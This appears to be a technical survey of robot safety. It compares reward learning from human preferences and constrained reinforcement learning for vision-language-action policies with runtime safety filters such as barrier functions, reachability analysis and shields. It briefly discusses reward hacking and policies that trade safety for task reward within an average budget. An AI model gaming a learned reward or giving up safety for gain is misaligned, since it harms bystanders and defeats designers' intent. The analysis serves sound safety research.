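# Learned preference models and control-theoretic safety filters in robots: should safety be learned or enforced separately?

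## Preference models, safety filters and the choice between them

Engineers who build robots around trained neural networks have two broad ways of keeping them from doing harm. They can train the network to avoid dangerous behavior, or they can add a separate mechanism that changes dangerous commands before they reach the motors. Training for safety grew out of machine learning, where researchers shape behavior with rewards and human feedback. Enforcing it separately grew out of control theory and formal verification, where researchers model a machine and prove things about it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) called the learning and verification views of safety "mostly isolated" from each other. An engineer can use both approaches, and much of the argument is over which one to mainly rely on.

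A robot's policy is the program that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Programmers once wrote policies by hand and could read them line by line. Now the policy is usually a trained neural network. A prominent type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a network that has already learned from images and text. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs robot motion. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a news item on a recent model called NEO-VLA, describes the usual design, in which an image encoder compresses the camera picture into features, a language model processes those features together with the instruction, and the system outputs the robot's movements. NEO-VLA drops the separate encoder because compression loses edges and depth that fine manipulation needs. It completed 95.3% of the tasks in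 LIBERO, a simulated test of manipulation.

NEO-VLA's developers cannot tell from the network's two billion parameters how the robot will behave near a person. They can run it and count what happens, which is how they got the 95.3%. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, conclude that nobody can certify the safety of such models "by inspection" and that a separate safety layer is therefore indispensable. Others would rather train the model itself to behave safely, usually with a reward learned from people.

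### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so someone has to define the reward. A programmer can write a formula for distance traveled, but nobody has one for handing over a mug considerately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed fitting the reward to people's choices between examples of behavior, and much subsequent work follows their method.

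The method runs three processes at once. The policy acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it toward behavior with a higher predicted reward. Meanwhile, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behavior and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare. A second neural network, the preference model, learns to score clips to fit all the choices so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and a simulated robotics task required about 700 answers.

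The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

R(A) is the total reward that the network gives clip A, summed over the clip's time steps. The function sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so equal totals give a probability of 50% and a large lead gives a probability near 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log(p) over all comparisons, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice.

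Suppose a robot arm passes a screwdriver across a workbench in two ways. Both motions deliver it, but one keeps well clear of a coworker's face and the other does not. If 95% of people choose the careful motion, the scores that fit their choices satisfy

R(careful) − R(careless) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

Suppose the careless motion also delivers a second part in the same minute, which the model scores at 3.5. The careless motion then scores 0.56 higher overall, and training that maximizes R will favor it. Any task gain above 2.94 has the same effect, because a preference model gives harm only a finite penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

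The learned reward gap between a careful and a careless motion depends on how consistently people reject the careless one, and does not directly reflect how bad the harm is. It also grows only logarithmically. The gap is 2.94 at 95% agreement, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%, so cutting the share of dissenters fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, raises it by a factor of about 2.3. If annotators see a chipped cup and a broken wrist each compared only with a careful motion, and reject both equally often, the two harms get the same penalty. Comparing the cup directly with the wrist would separate them, but somebody has to think of that comparison and produce the clips. Rewards also add up over a task, so a careless style that gains 0.1 per time step offsets one 2.94 lapse after 30 steps.

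Even if people unanimously reject serious harm, a trained preference model gives it only a finite penalty. A defender of preference models could reply that unanimity implies an infinite penalty, and in the formula it does, because if everyone picks the careful clip, the fit keeps improving as the reward gap between the clips widens without limit. In Christiano and colleagues' system, even 95% agreement implies an infinite gap. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability is 0.9 × sigmoid(gap) + 0.05, which never quite reaches 95%. In a real training run, however, the gap stays finite because training penalizes large network weights and eventually stops. I would not want a regularization coefficient to determine whether a robot injures my wrist, and unanimity gives no firmer protection.

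Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that asking only which of two motions is better gives no clear answer when one is faster and the other safer. Their annotators name the qualities they are judging, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. Torne and colleagues also warn that combining the qualities into one score makes the policy more likely to reward hack, that is, to find high-scoring behavior nobody wanted. Across four real and two simulated tasks, their policies beat methods based on success labels or single preferences by 38 percentage points. With this method, safety has its own score and a user can ask the policy for a high one, but nothing blocks a motion that scores low.

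Other teams have changed who judges or what is judged. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model labels the clips instead of a person. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the paths of self-driving vehicles, with annotators choosing the more ethical of two. *Robometer* (2026) drops the formula and uses one network that takes both videos as input together, which raised its trajectory-ranking score from 0.325 to 0.655. Better measurement makes the trade-off between safety and other goals more accurate, but a policy that maximizes one total can still give up some safety to gain elsewhere. Constrained training avoids this exchange by keeping the expected amount of unsafe behavior below a limit, a setup called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), though a limit on the average still allows single accidents.

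### Failure sets, safe sets and filters

Control theorists start from physical states rather than opinions about behavior. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey that brings several rival techniques under one theory, supplies most of the vocabulary. The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The failure set contains the states that the robot must never enter, such as contact with a person. The safe set contains states outside the failure set from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. In the survey's example, a drone is unsafe even before it hits anything if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away.

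It is harder to find a safe set large enough for a robot to work in than to find just any safe set. A robot that never moves is already in a safe set, but Hsu and colleagues remark that it may not satisfy its buyers.

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes (the nominal action) at runtime and changes it if it would take the robot out of the safe set. It has a monitor that does the checking, a rule for intervening, and a fallback policy that may never be used but can keep the robot safe, for instance by braking. The monitor approves an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterward. If the fallback works now, every approved action therefore leaves it working at the next control cycle, and the guarantee continues for as long as the robot runs.

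Hsu and colleagues also prove a result that forms a large part of the case for enforcing safety separately. A perfect filter uses the largest possible safe set and overrides only actions that would take the robot out of it. With such a filter, a policy designed without regard for safety can perform as well as the best safe policy. One team could then build the policy and another the filter, without either needing to know the other's work. But they add that nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters approximate it, and they differ in what they sacrifice to do so.

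For example, a cart is driving straight at a person standing still 1.0 m away. The failure set is every position less than 0.4 m from the person, so the clearance beyond that margin is h = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 m. The cart can brake at 2 m/s².

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a filter enforces on it:

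dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. The condition limits how fast h may fall. The robot may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and h may not fall at all on the edge. Some earlier barrier methods stopped the robot from moving any closer to the edge, which Ames and colleagues describe as stronger than safety requires.

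At every control cycle the filter looks for the action u that meets the condition and lies nearest to the nominal action:

minimize ½ ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

This is a quadratic program. For many machines, motion depends linearly on the command, so the condition is linear in u and a computer can solve the program within a control cycle. If the nominal action already meets the condition, it is the solution.

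For the cart, the command is the approach speed v. The clearance shrinks at this speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α h. The filter caps the speed at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 m/s when α = 0.5 per second, and at 1.2 m/s when α = 2 per second. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.3 m/s at the lower, more cautious α and leaves it unchanged at the higher one.

Braking at 2 m/s² from speed v takes v²/4 meters, so with 0.6 m of room the cart can safely go up to √2.4, or about 1.55 m/s. The filter with α = 0.5 forbids every speed between 0.3 and 1.55 m/s, even though all of them are safe. A filter that blocks safe actions is called conservative, and the opposite is a permissive filter. Whether a given α makes the filter conservative or permissive depends on the distance, as the same comparison at other distances shows.

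| Clearance h | Cap with α = 0.5 | Cap with α = 2 | Fastest speed from which the cart can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 2.45 m/s |

With α = 2, the filter is too strict at close range and dangerous farther out. At a clearance of 1.5 m it permits 3.0 m/s, a speed from which the cart needs 2.25 m to stop, but the person is only 1.9 m away. Even at 0.6 m, a cart that follows the falling cap from 1.2 m/s must decelerate at α² h = 2.4 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

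The error is to assume that a command can set speed instantly. Motors produce force, which changes speed only gradually. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints in robotics have this form, and they describe two fixes. An exponential CBF places the condition on the second derivative of h, where the motor force does appear. The other fix simulates an emergency maneuver, such as hard braking, from the current state and uses the smallest clearance along the way as the barrier. For the cart, this barrier is 0.6 − v²/4, which reaches zero at 1.55 m/s. The filter then accounts for the braking limit and recovers nearly all of the speed lost with the simple version.

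Finding a valid barrier is harder for a more complicated machine, and Hsu and colleagues report no general method for it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list two further open problems for filters of this type. Sometimes no available action meets the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. The robot can also deadlock. If the policy keeps proposing "forward" and the nearest permitted action is "stop", the cart can stand in front of the person indefinitely, even though it could drive around them.

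### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set directly, so the designer does not have to guess a barrier. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game between two players. The robot's controller steers away from the failure set, while the disturbance, which represents wind, slipping wheels, other people and errors in the model, pushes the robot toward it. The disturbance can respond instantly to each control, which no real gust of wind does. A robot that is safe against this disturbance is also safe against any milder one.

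The computation begins with a margin function g(x), the distance from state x to the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside it. It then works backward in time. In the discrete form that Hsu and colleagues use, the value at the final step is g itself, and each earlier value is

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

where u is the control, d the disturbance and f the model that gives the next state. In words, the value of a state is the smaller of its margin now and the value the controller can secure at the next step against the worst disturbance. A computer repeats this for every point on a grid of states until the numbers stop changing. The continuous-time version is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, hence the name.

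The final value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from state x, if it acts optimally and the disturbances are as bad as the model permits. States with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The calculation also yields a fallback policy, which is to take the control that keeps V highest. The filter allows a nominal action if V will stay at or above zero afterward under any disturbance in the model, and otherwise applies the fallback.

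With the person standing still, the cart's value is 0.6 − v²/4, the same expression that the braking maneuver gave. At 1.0 m/s the value is 0.35 m, and the filter does nothing. If the person can walk toward the cart at up to 0.5 m/s, the filter must also allow for the distance they cover, counted here only until the cart stops. Braking from speed v takes v/2 seconds, during which the person covers up to v/4 meters, so the cart needs v²/4 + v/4 ≤ 0.6. Allowing for this disturbance lowers the highest safe speed from 1.55 to about 1.13 m/s.

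A filter that brakes fully only at the last moment can also make a robot jerk, especially when the policy keeps driving it toward the limit. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Where V is smooth, it is a valid CBF, so a quadratic program can use it to slow the robot gradually.

The bigger drawback is computation. Every extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Weekly and Bayen have made the calculation much faster by using graphics processors. With 31 grid points per variable, they can recompute a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough to update the safe set inside a robot's control loop when the wind or the floor changes. With 51 points, the same problem takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times their time limit. An arm with seven joints has fourteen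 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and 51 points for each variable would make a grid of roughly 8 × 10²³ cells. Weekly and Bayen say that they "only move the constants", meaning that the grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables. They propose their method as a filter beneath VLAs but have not yet tested it in that role. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but without the guarantee that made the method attractive.

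### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks actions that could break a formal rule. It is computed from the rule and a finite model of the system. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "an opened valve stays open for three seconds". They describe the environment with a finite set of abstract states, coarse enough to search completely. The rule and the description together define a game in which the environment picks what happens and the system picks the action. An algorithm finds the winning region, the states from which the system can obey the rule forever no matter what the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside this region.

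The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 liters.

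The cart fits the same scheme if we divide its path into 0.2 m cells and time into steps of a third of a second. It can move at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step (0, 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8 m/s), and in each step it can keep its speed or change it by one level. A change of one level takes 1.8 m/s², which is within the capacity of its brakes. To be cautious, we assume that the cart travels each step at the higher of its old and new speeds. The rule is "never enter the margin", and the margin begins three cells ahead.

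From speed 2 the cart needs 2 + 1 = 3 cells to stop, so it is just inside the winning region, and the shield allows only "slower". From speed 1 the shield allows "slower" and "same" but blocks "faster", because speeding up would put the cart one cell outside the margin at speed 2, where it would need three cells to stop. If the person may also move one cell closer per step while the cart is moving, stopping from speed 2 takes five cells, so that speed is no longer safe at this distance.

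On this grid the fastest safe speed is 1.2 m/s, although the real limit is 1.55 m/s. A cart doing 1.4 m/s has to be treated as doing 1.8 m/s, which requires six cells. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. As the cart shows, this means that a shield blocks only what its finite model forces it to block, and any conservatism comes from the coarseness of the model. A finer grid would make the shield less conservative, but it would also make the game larger. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to models with uncertain transition probabilities and proves that the rule holds with at least a chosen probability.

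The three families also intervene differently, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) names each kind of intervention. A shield that removes unsafe options before the policy chooses performs action masking. Switching to a fallback is action replacement, and moving to the nearest permitted action, as the quadratic program does, is action projection.

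### What the guarantees assume

A safety guarantee means that a specified kind of failure will not happen under specified conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a filter, those conditions are a correct model, correct sensing and an explicitly defined failure set. Critics sometimes object that guarantees imply absolute safety, which no machine can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misinterpretation.

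A safety filter's guarantee depends first on an accurate model. If the floor is wet and the cart brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2, it can stop in 0.6 m only from about 1.10 m/s. A filter that still assumes 2 m/s² will approve 1.5 m/s, and the cart will enter the margin even though the proof contains no error. In the game Alshiekh and colleagues define, any event that contradicts the finite model explicitly counts as a win for the system, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Kushwaha and Biron call the need for such prior knowledge a key drawback of shields.

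Sensing errors cause the same problem. If the cameras place the person at 1.0 m but the true distance is 0.8 m, the highest safe speed is about 1.26 m/s. Some filters treat whatever is unknown as dangerous. Hsu and colleagues describe one for unmapped surroundings that lets a robot go only as fast as it can stop within space it has already seen to be free. A CBF also helps somewhat, because its condition drives the state back when noise pushes it slightly out of the safe set, but this is of little use if the state just outside is a collision.

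A conservative filter can keep the cart safe despite these errors. The cart is safe at 0.3 m/s both on the wet floor and with the bad camera. At 1.5 m/s, it uses nearly all the room that the mathematics allows and is safe in neither case. Some apparent overcaution therefore protects against errors in the model. But nobody chose α = 0.5 by working out how wet the floor might be, and a margin of unknown size is hard to defend to a customer who wants a faster cart. Including a wet floor or a walking person in the disturbance takes longer, but it shows what the lower speed protects against.

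The failure set is a different kind of assumption, because better physics does not improve it. Physical harm, such as a collision or a fall, depends on positions, speeds and forces, so an engineer can write it as a region of states. Semantic harm depends on what objects and actions mean in context. Examples include carrying a full cup over a laptop and, in a case Torne and colleagues mention, pointing a knife toward someone while setting the table. The arm may stay half a meter from everyone throughout. Even when it works correctly, a filter whose failure set contains only contact will approve both motions.

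Filters can in principle prevent semantic harm. Once someone adds the laptop's position and the cup's contents to the state and declares the space above the laptop off limits, keeping the cup out of that space is an ordinary geometric problem, and the same mathematics applies. But someone has to anticipate each hazard, whether a laptop, a sleeping cat or an open paint tin, and the robot has to recognize it. People who compare clips don't need such a list, because they can see the laptop and choose the motion that avoids it.

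Gu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that a bump against another vehicle provides its own training signal, but whether a self-driving car should cut into a queue depends on users' ethical judgment, which the car has to learn from people. They also acknowledge that people may misstate what is safe, that different people hold different values, and that a malicious user could deliberately mislead the robot.

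Later training can also erase what a robot has learned about meaning. According to DoNews, NEO-VLA's developers found that the model lost its ability to understand and produce text when they trained it only on robot actions. Its success rate in unfamiliar simulated scenes was 10.7%, compared with 69.4% when they mixed image-and-text material into the training. They did not test whether it still connected liquids with damage to laptops, but that knowledge would have come from the same pretraining as its ability to use text.

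## SafeVLA: safety trained into the policy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA to avoid household accidents by setting a limit on safety violations. No filter checks the finished policy's actions, so its safety depends entirely on training.

Robots that have learned only to finish tasks can behave unsafely while doing them. A video on the *SafeVLA* project page shows one such robot in a simulated house, instructed to find a bowl and hold it. The robot pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm before completing the task.

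### Training with a budget

In a CMDP, the policy π earns a reward r for progress on its task and incurs a cost c for unsafe behavior. Training solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ b

E is the average over episodes, b is the budget, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The policy must keep its average cost at or below b, even if exceeding b would earn more task reward.

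Gradient-based training cannot apply such a limit directly. Zhang and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

minimize over π, maximize over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(π) + λ (J_c(π) − b)

The software alternates between two steps. It improves the policy slightly using the current λ, and then it corrects λ according to how far the average cost is from the budget:

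λ_new = λ + α (J_c − b)

In SafeVLA, λ starts at 0.001 and α is 0.035. The budget for the navigation task is 2.32. If the robot's average cost is 12.32, λ rises by 0.35, and the next policy update puts about 26% of its weight on reducing cost and the rest on the task. If the average later drops to 1.32, λ falls by 0.035 per update and the task regains weight. Because λ adjusts during training, nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance. When Zhang and colleagues tried fixed penalties instead, every one that met the cost limit gave a lower success rate.

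Someone still has to choose the budget. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the final cost of a policy trained only for the task. This is common practice, but it makes the amount of harm permitted depend on how dangerous that policy was.

### From hazards to costs

Zhang and colleagues call their procedure the Integrated Safety Approach. It starts with safety predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that the simulator runs on the robot's behavior. They wrote tests for five hazards:

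- Corners: the robot collides in a spot where little of the surrounding floor is reachable.
- Blind spots: it hits something that its cameras saw recently but no longer show.
- Fragile collections: it disturbs objects that stand close together.
- Critical points: it brings down an object that was already unstable. The simulator finds these by giving every object a tiny push and noting which ones move.
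- Dangerous equipment: it touches anything on a list that includes gas canisters and handsaws.

The simulator has the floor plan and the position of every object, while the policy receives only two camera images and an instruction. A filter in a real kitchen would have to detect from images, in a fraction of a second, that a knife is about to slide off the counter. Learned safety has an advantage here because it needs that information only in simulation, during training. But someone still had to put the handsaw on the list, just as someone has to define a filter's failure set.

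The next stage is to elicit unsafe behavior, because a policy cannot learn to avoid accidents that never happen in training. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and made the five hazards occur often. These scenes mattered more than the constraint itself. The same constrained training in plain one-room scenes gave a navigation cost of 5.01 instead of 1.85, slightly worse than training with an ordinary fixed penalty in the full scenes.

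Each violation then becomes a cost of 1. For a hazard that develops over several steps, the software assigns the cost to the last step. The five costs are added into one total with one multiplier, so bumping a door frame counts as much as knocking down a knife. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment needs weights for severity and leave them for later work.

### Results in simulated houses

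The evaluation used houses the policy had not seen in training. The robot had up to 600 steps to find an object, pick one up, or do both ("fetch"). SPOC, the VLA that SafeVLA starts from, learned by imitation alone. FLaRe adds reinforcement learning for task success, and one variant also applies a fixed penalty for violations.

| Policy | Navigation: success, cost | Pick-up: success, cost | Fetch: success, cost |
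|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0%, 13.50 | 86.0%, 10.29 | 14.0%, 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was higher on all three. Safety and usefulness seem to conflict less than one might expect in a cluttered house, where getting stuck behind a door is unsafe and also keeps the robot from doing its task.

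SafeVLA was also much safer than FLaRe when unfamiliar goals and instructions made nearly every attempt fail. Its safety cost averaged 2.20 per episode, against 71.68 for FLaRe. It usually explored cautiously for a while and then stopped moving, whereas FLaRe kept colliding with things.

The correlation between cost and success shrank from −0.39 to −0.18, which supports a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safety has become largely independent of task success. They dismiss the remaining correlation because its p-value of 0.014 misses a 1% threshold, but it would count as significant at the more usual 5%.

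SafeVLA reduced corner costs from 7.79 under FLaRe to 0.54, and blind-spot costs from 3.73 to 1.09. More worryingly, the cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These counts are small and the rise may be due to chance, but a single limit on the combined cost of all five hazards allows it. Training can meet that limit by removing thousands of harmless bumps even if the robot touches the handsaw more often.

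To test generalization, Zhang and colleagues changed the colors, lighting and materials of the houses. Navigation cost rose to 3.10 with new colors, 2.49 with new lighting, 2.98 with new materials and 3.21 with all three changed. These figures are far below FLaRe's 12.36 in ordinary houses, but all exceed the budget of 2.32. The multiplier operates only during training, so nothing brings the average cost back down if the houses look different afterward.

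The SafeVLA paper also used GPT-4 to find hazards outside the original five, such as collisions with walls and fallen objects. SafeVLA's total cost on these was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original tests already caught 95% to 100% of the same incidents, so the new hazards mostly overlapped with the old ones. Better evidence that the low cost generalizes comes from 81 other types of scene, including shops and hospitals, where it averaged 1.0 against FLaRe's 10.5. The evidence from a physical two-armed robot consists of videos of a single pick-up task.

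### What an average permits

Suppose each failure costs one unit and the budget is 0.01 per episode. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 100 episodes a day could then fail about 100 times a day and still satisfy the constraint.

The failures need not be spread evenly, either. If a person steps in front of the robot in one episode out of a hundred, a policy that hits the person every time but incurs no cost in the other episodes has an expected cost of 0.01, which meets the budget. SafeVLA's actual budgets are far looser than this. Its 200 navigation tests contained about 370 units of violation, or 1.85 per episode, although one long collision can account for several units.

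Setting the budget b to zero can make the policy neglect its task. The average cost is never negative, so with b = 0, λ can never fall. Any remaining violation, including a false alarm from one of the predicates, keeps raising the penalty until the task hardly counts. Zhang and colleagues found that even tightening the budget from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's cost could slightly reduce success. Even if the policy completed ten thousand test episodes without a failure, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and only in houses like the ones tested.

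Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the average over the worst episodes instead of all episodes. This would catch the policy that hits everyone it meets, if enough people appear in training, but it would still only limit an average.

### A reachability critic inside training

*VLSA*, a 2025 proposal for a runtime filter, argues that this kind of training makes safety only a soft objective, with nothing to enforce it while the robot runs. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, agree and add that the multiplier in the Lagrangian method tends to oscillate, because it rises after the policy has been unsafe and falls after it has been safe. They also object that the method's outcome depends heavily on the training settings.

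SafeVLA's training records show little oscillation. In navigation, the cost dropped below the limit within about a million of the 15 million training steps and stayed there. The objection about settings has more support. When Zhang and colleagues tried two other versions of the Lagrangian update, the pick-up cost rose from 0.37 to 1.65 with one and 2.27 with the other.

Tayal and Nambi's remedy borrows from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They train a second network, a safety critic Q, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe after taking action a in the situation shown by camera image o:

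Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(o) + γ min { ℓ(o), average over o′ of max over a′ of Q(o′, a′) }

Here ℓ(o) is the current safety margin, and o′ is the next image. The formula closely follows the classical recursion, except that it averages over what happened in training instead of assuming the worst disturbance. A network estimates Q from recorded experience, so the method needs neither a grid nor a model of the robot's physics. It also has no guarantee of safety, and Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety claims as empirical.

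The critic then determines what each training update optimizes. If Q for the policy's chosen action is above a small threshold δ, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it leaves out the task reward and pushes the action toward higher Q. The policy incurs no safety penalty in the middle of an empty room, which should make it less cautious there. Tayal and Nambi still use a multiplier to set the strength of the safety push, based on how average cost compares with a budget, but they apply it only in risky situations. The finished policy runs without the critic.

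Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes and ShieldVLA in 68%, with average costs of 1.82 and 1.44. In the fetch task, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of episodes at an average cost of 8.98, and ShieldVLA in 49% at 5.50. Across five simulated environments, the average gain in success was 13 percentage points. They report an average cost reduction of 57%, but their published figures give a 55% reduction in summed cost, or 47% if each environment counts equally.

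An ablation on a small wheeled robot separates the effects of the critic and the gate. SafeVLA's safety cost was 14.6. Using the new critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty reduced it to 7.8, and adding the gate reduced it to 6.9, so most of the safety gain came from a better signal of danger. The gate mainly improved success, which rose from 33% to 54% as the robot became less hesitant.

That signal depends on ℓ, which Tayal and Nambi get from a vision-language model that rates each camera frame for hazards such as nearby obstacles. In the household navigation task, the model rated a frame from an unsafe episode as more hazardous than one from a safe episode 54.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Most frames in an unsafe episode are harmless, so the figure understates the quality of the ratings, but it is still weak support for a gate. The method is also still sensitive to its settings,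 though to different ones. On a simple simulated car, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82.

### Costs predicted by a video model

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both learn from simulated accidents during policy training. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The developers first trained the world model on 1,500 simulated robot runs per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. For each instruction, the policy then proposes 16 sequences of actions. One network uses the predicted frames to assess whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at every step. A Lagrangian update reinforces sequences that do better on the task than the others and penalizes those that do worse on collisions.

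SafeDojo uses the average risk of the 16 riskiest steps in a sequence as its cost, so that a long stretch of safe motion cannot dilute a dangerous moment. However, a sequence with three steps where contact is certain and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget of 0.2. SafeDojo acknowledges that meeting this budget in imagined sequences does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

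The comparison with a filter is the most useful part for the dispute. SafeDojo's developers ran it against SafeVLA and against AEGIS, a CBF filter on an otherwise unchanged policy, in simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target. The averages over 16 tasks were:

| Method | Episodes without collision | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
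| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The AEGIS filter prevented the most collisions, but the robot performed its tasks worse with it than with no safety mechanism. SafeDojo would be the better choice for completing tasks safely, and AEGIS would be better only if collisions were the sole concern. The collision figure somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because a robot that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit anything. In one two-object task, AEGIS avoided every collision but never completed the task. With obstacles in new positions along the path, its lead in collision avoidance grew, to 88.5% compared with 75.9% for SafeVLA and 73.8% for SafeDojo.

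On real Franka arms, SafeDojo completed 70% of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 16% for AEGIS. SafeDojo's own developers ran these trials, ten for each of five tasks. The simulation results also support the complaint about settings. On one task, collision-free success rates were 38%, 58% and 26% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

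### Preferences with reasons

All these systems need a person or model to define what counts as a violation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead learn this from people's judgements. A person drives a simulated racing car for a few minutes inside a world model built from recorded drives, so any crash is imaginary. They then compare pairs of clips and give a reason for each choice, for example that the other car drove onto the grass. A planner uses the resulting preference model to choose the car's actions, without training a policy.

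The reasons enter through the labels. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives the preferred clip a label μ of 1. Here a choice made for safety can get μ = 1 and a choice made for any other reason μ = 0.75. The loss for one comparison is

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the person prefers that clip. Its slope with respect to the reward gap between the clips is p − μ. At the start of training p is 0.5, so a safety choice pulls on the model with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary choice with 0.25. While the model still ranks a pair wrongly, the safety label also produces the larger loss.

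Kazantzidis and colleagues say that such reasons can make the car prioritize the aspects of safety that users name. The loss supports this claim if "prioritize" means "give more weight to", but ordinary preferences can still outweigh safety. For example, three ordinary preferences for driving faster pull on the model with a combined strength of 0.75, more than one safety-based preference for driving slower. The safety label's advantage also depends on how far training has progressed. Once p passes 0.875, an ordinary label pulls harder than a safety label, though it now pulls toward a smaller gap.

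The finished model has the same limitation. An ordinary label of 0.75 gives a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. A safety label of 0.95 gives a gap of 2.94, the same as 95% agreement in the screwdriver example. Three ordinary advantages add up to 3.30, so a planner that maximizes total reward will drive over the pothole to get them. As with unanimous choices, even a label of 1 produces only a finite gap in practice. Kazantzidis and colleagues found in tests with real users that safety reasons can significantly improve safety, but they mention possible trade-offs with performance and other aspects of safety.

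Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *SafeDojo* treats training as sufficient. Zhang and colleagues want to build a layered system that includes physical safety measures, and *SafeDojo* recommends runtime monitoring and human oversight. In their results, training made accidents rarer and often made the robots more useful, which the AEGIS filter did not do. But a budget does not guarantee that a particular accident will never happen, so a buyer who needs that guarantee would still want something that checks the commands.

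## VLSA: a collision filter added to a finished policy

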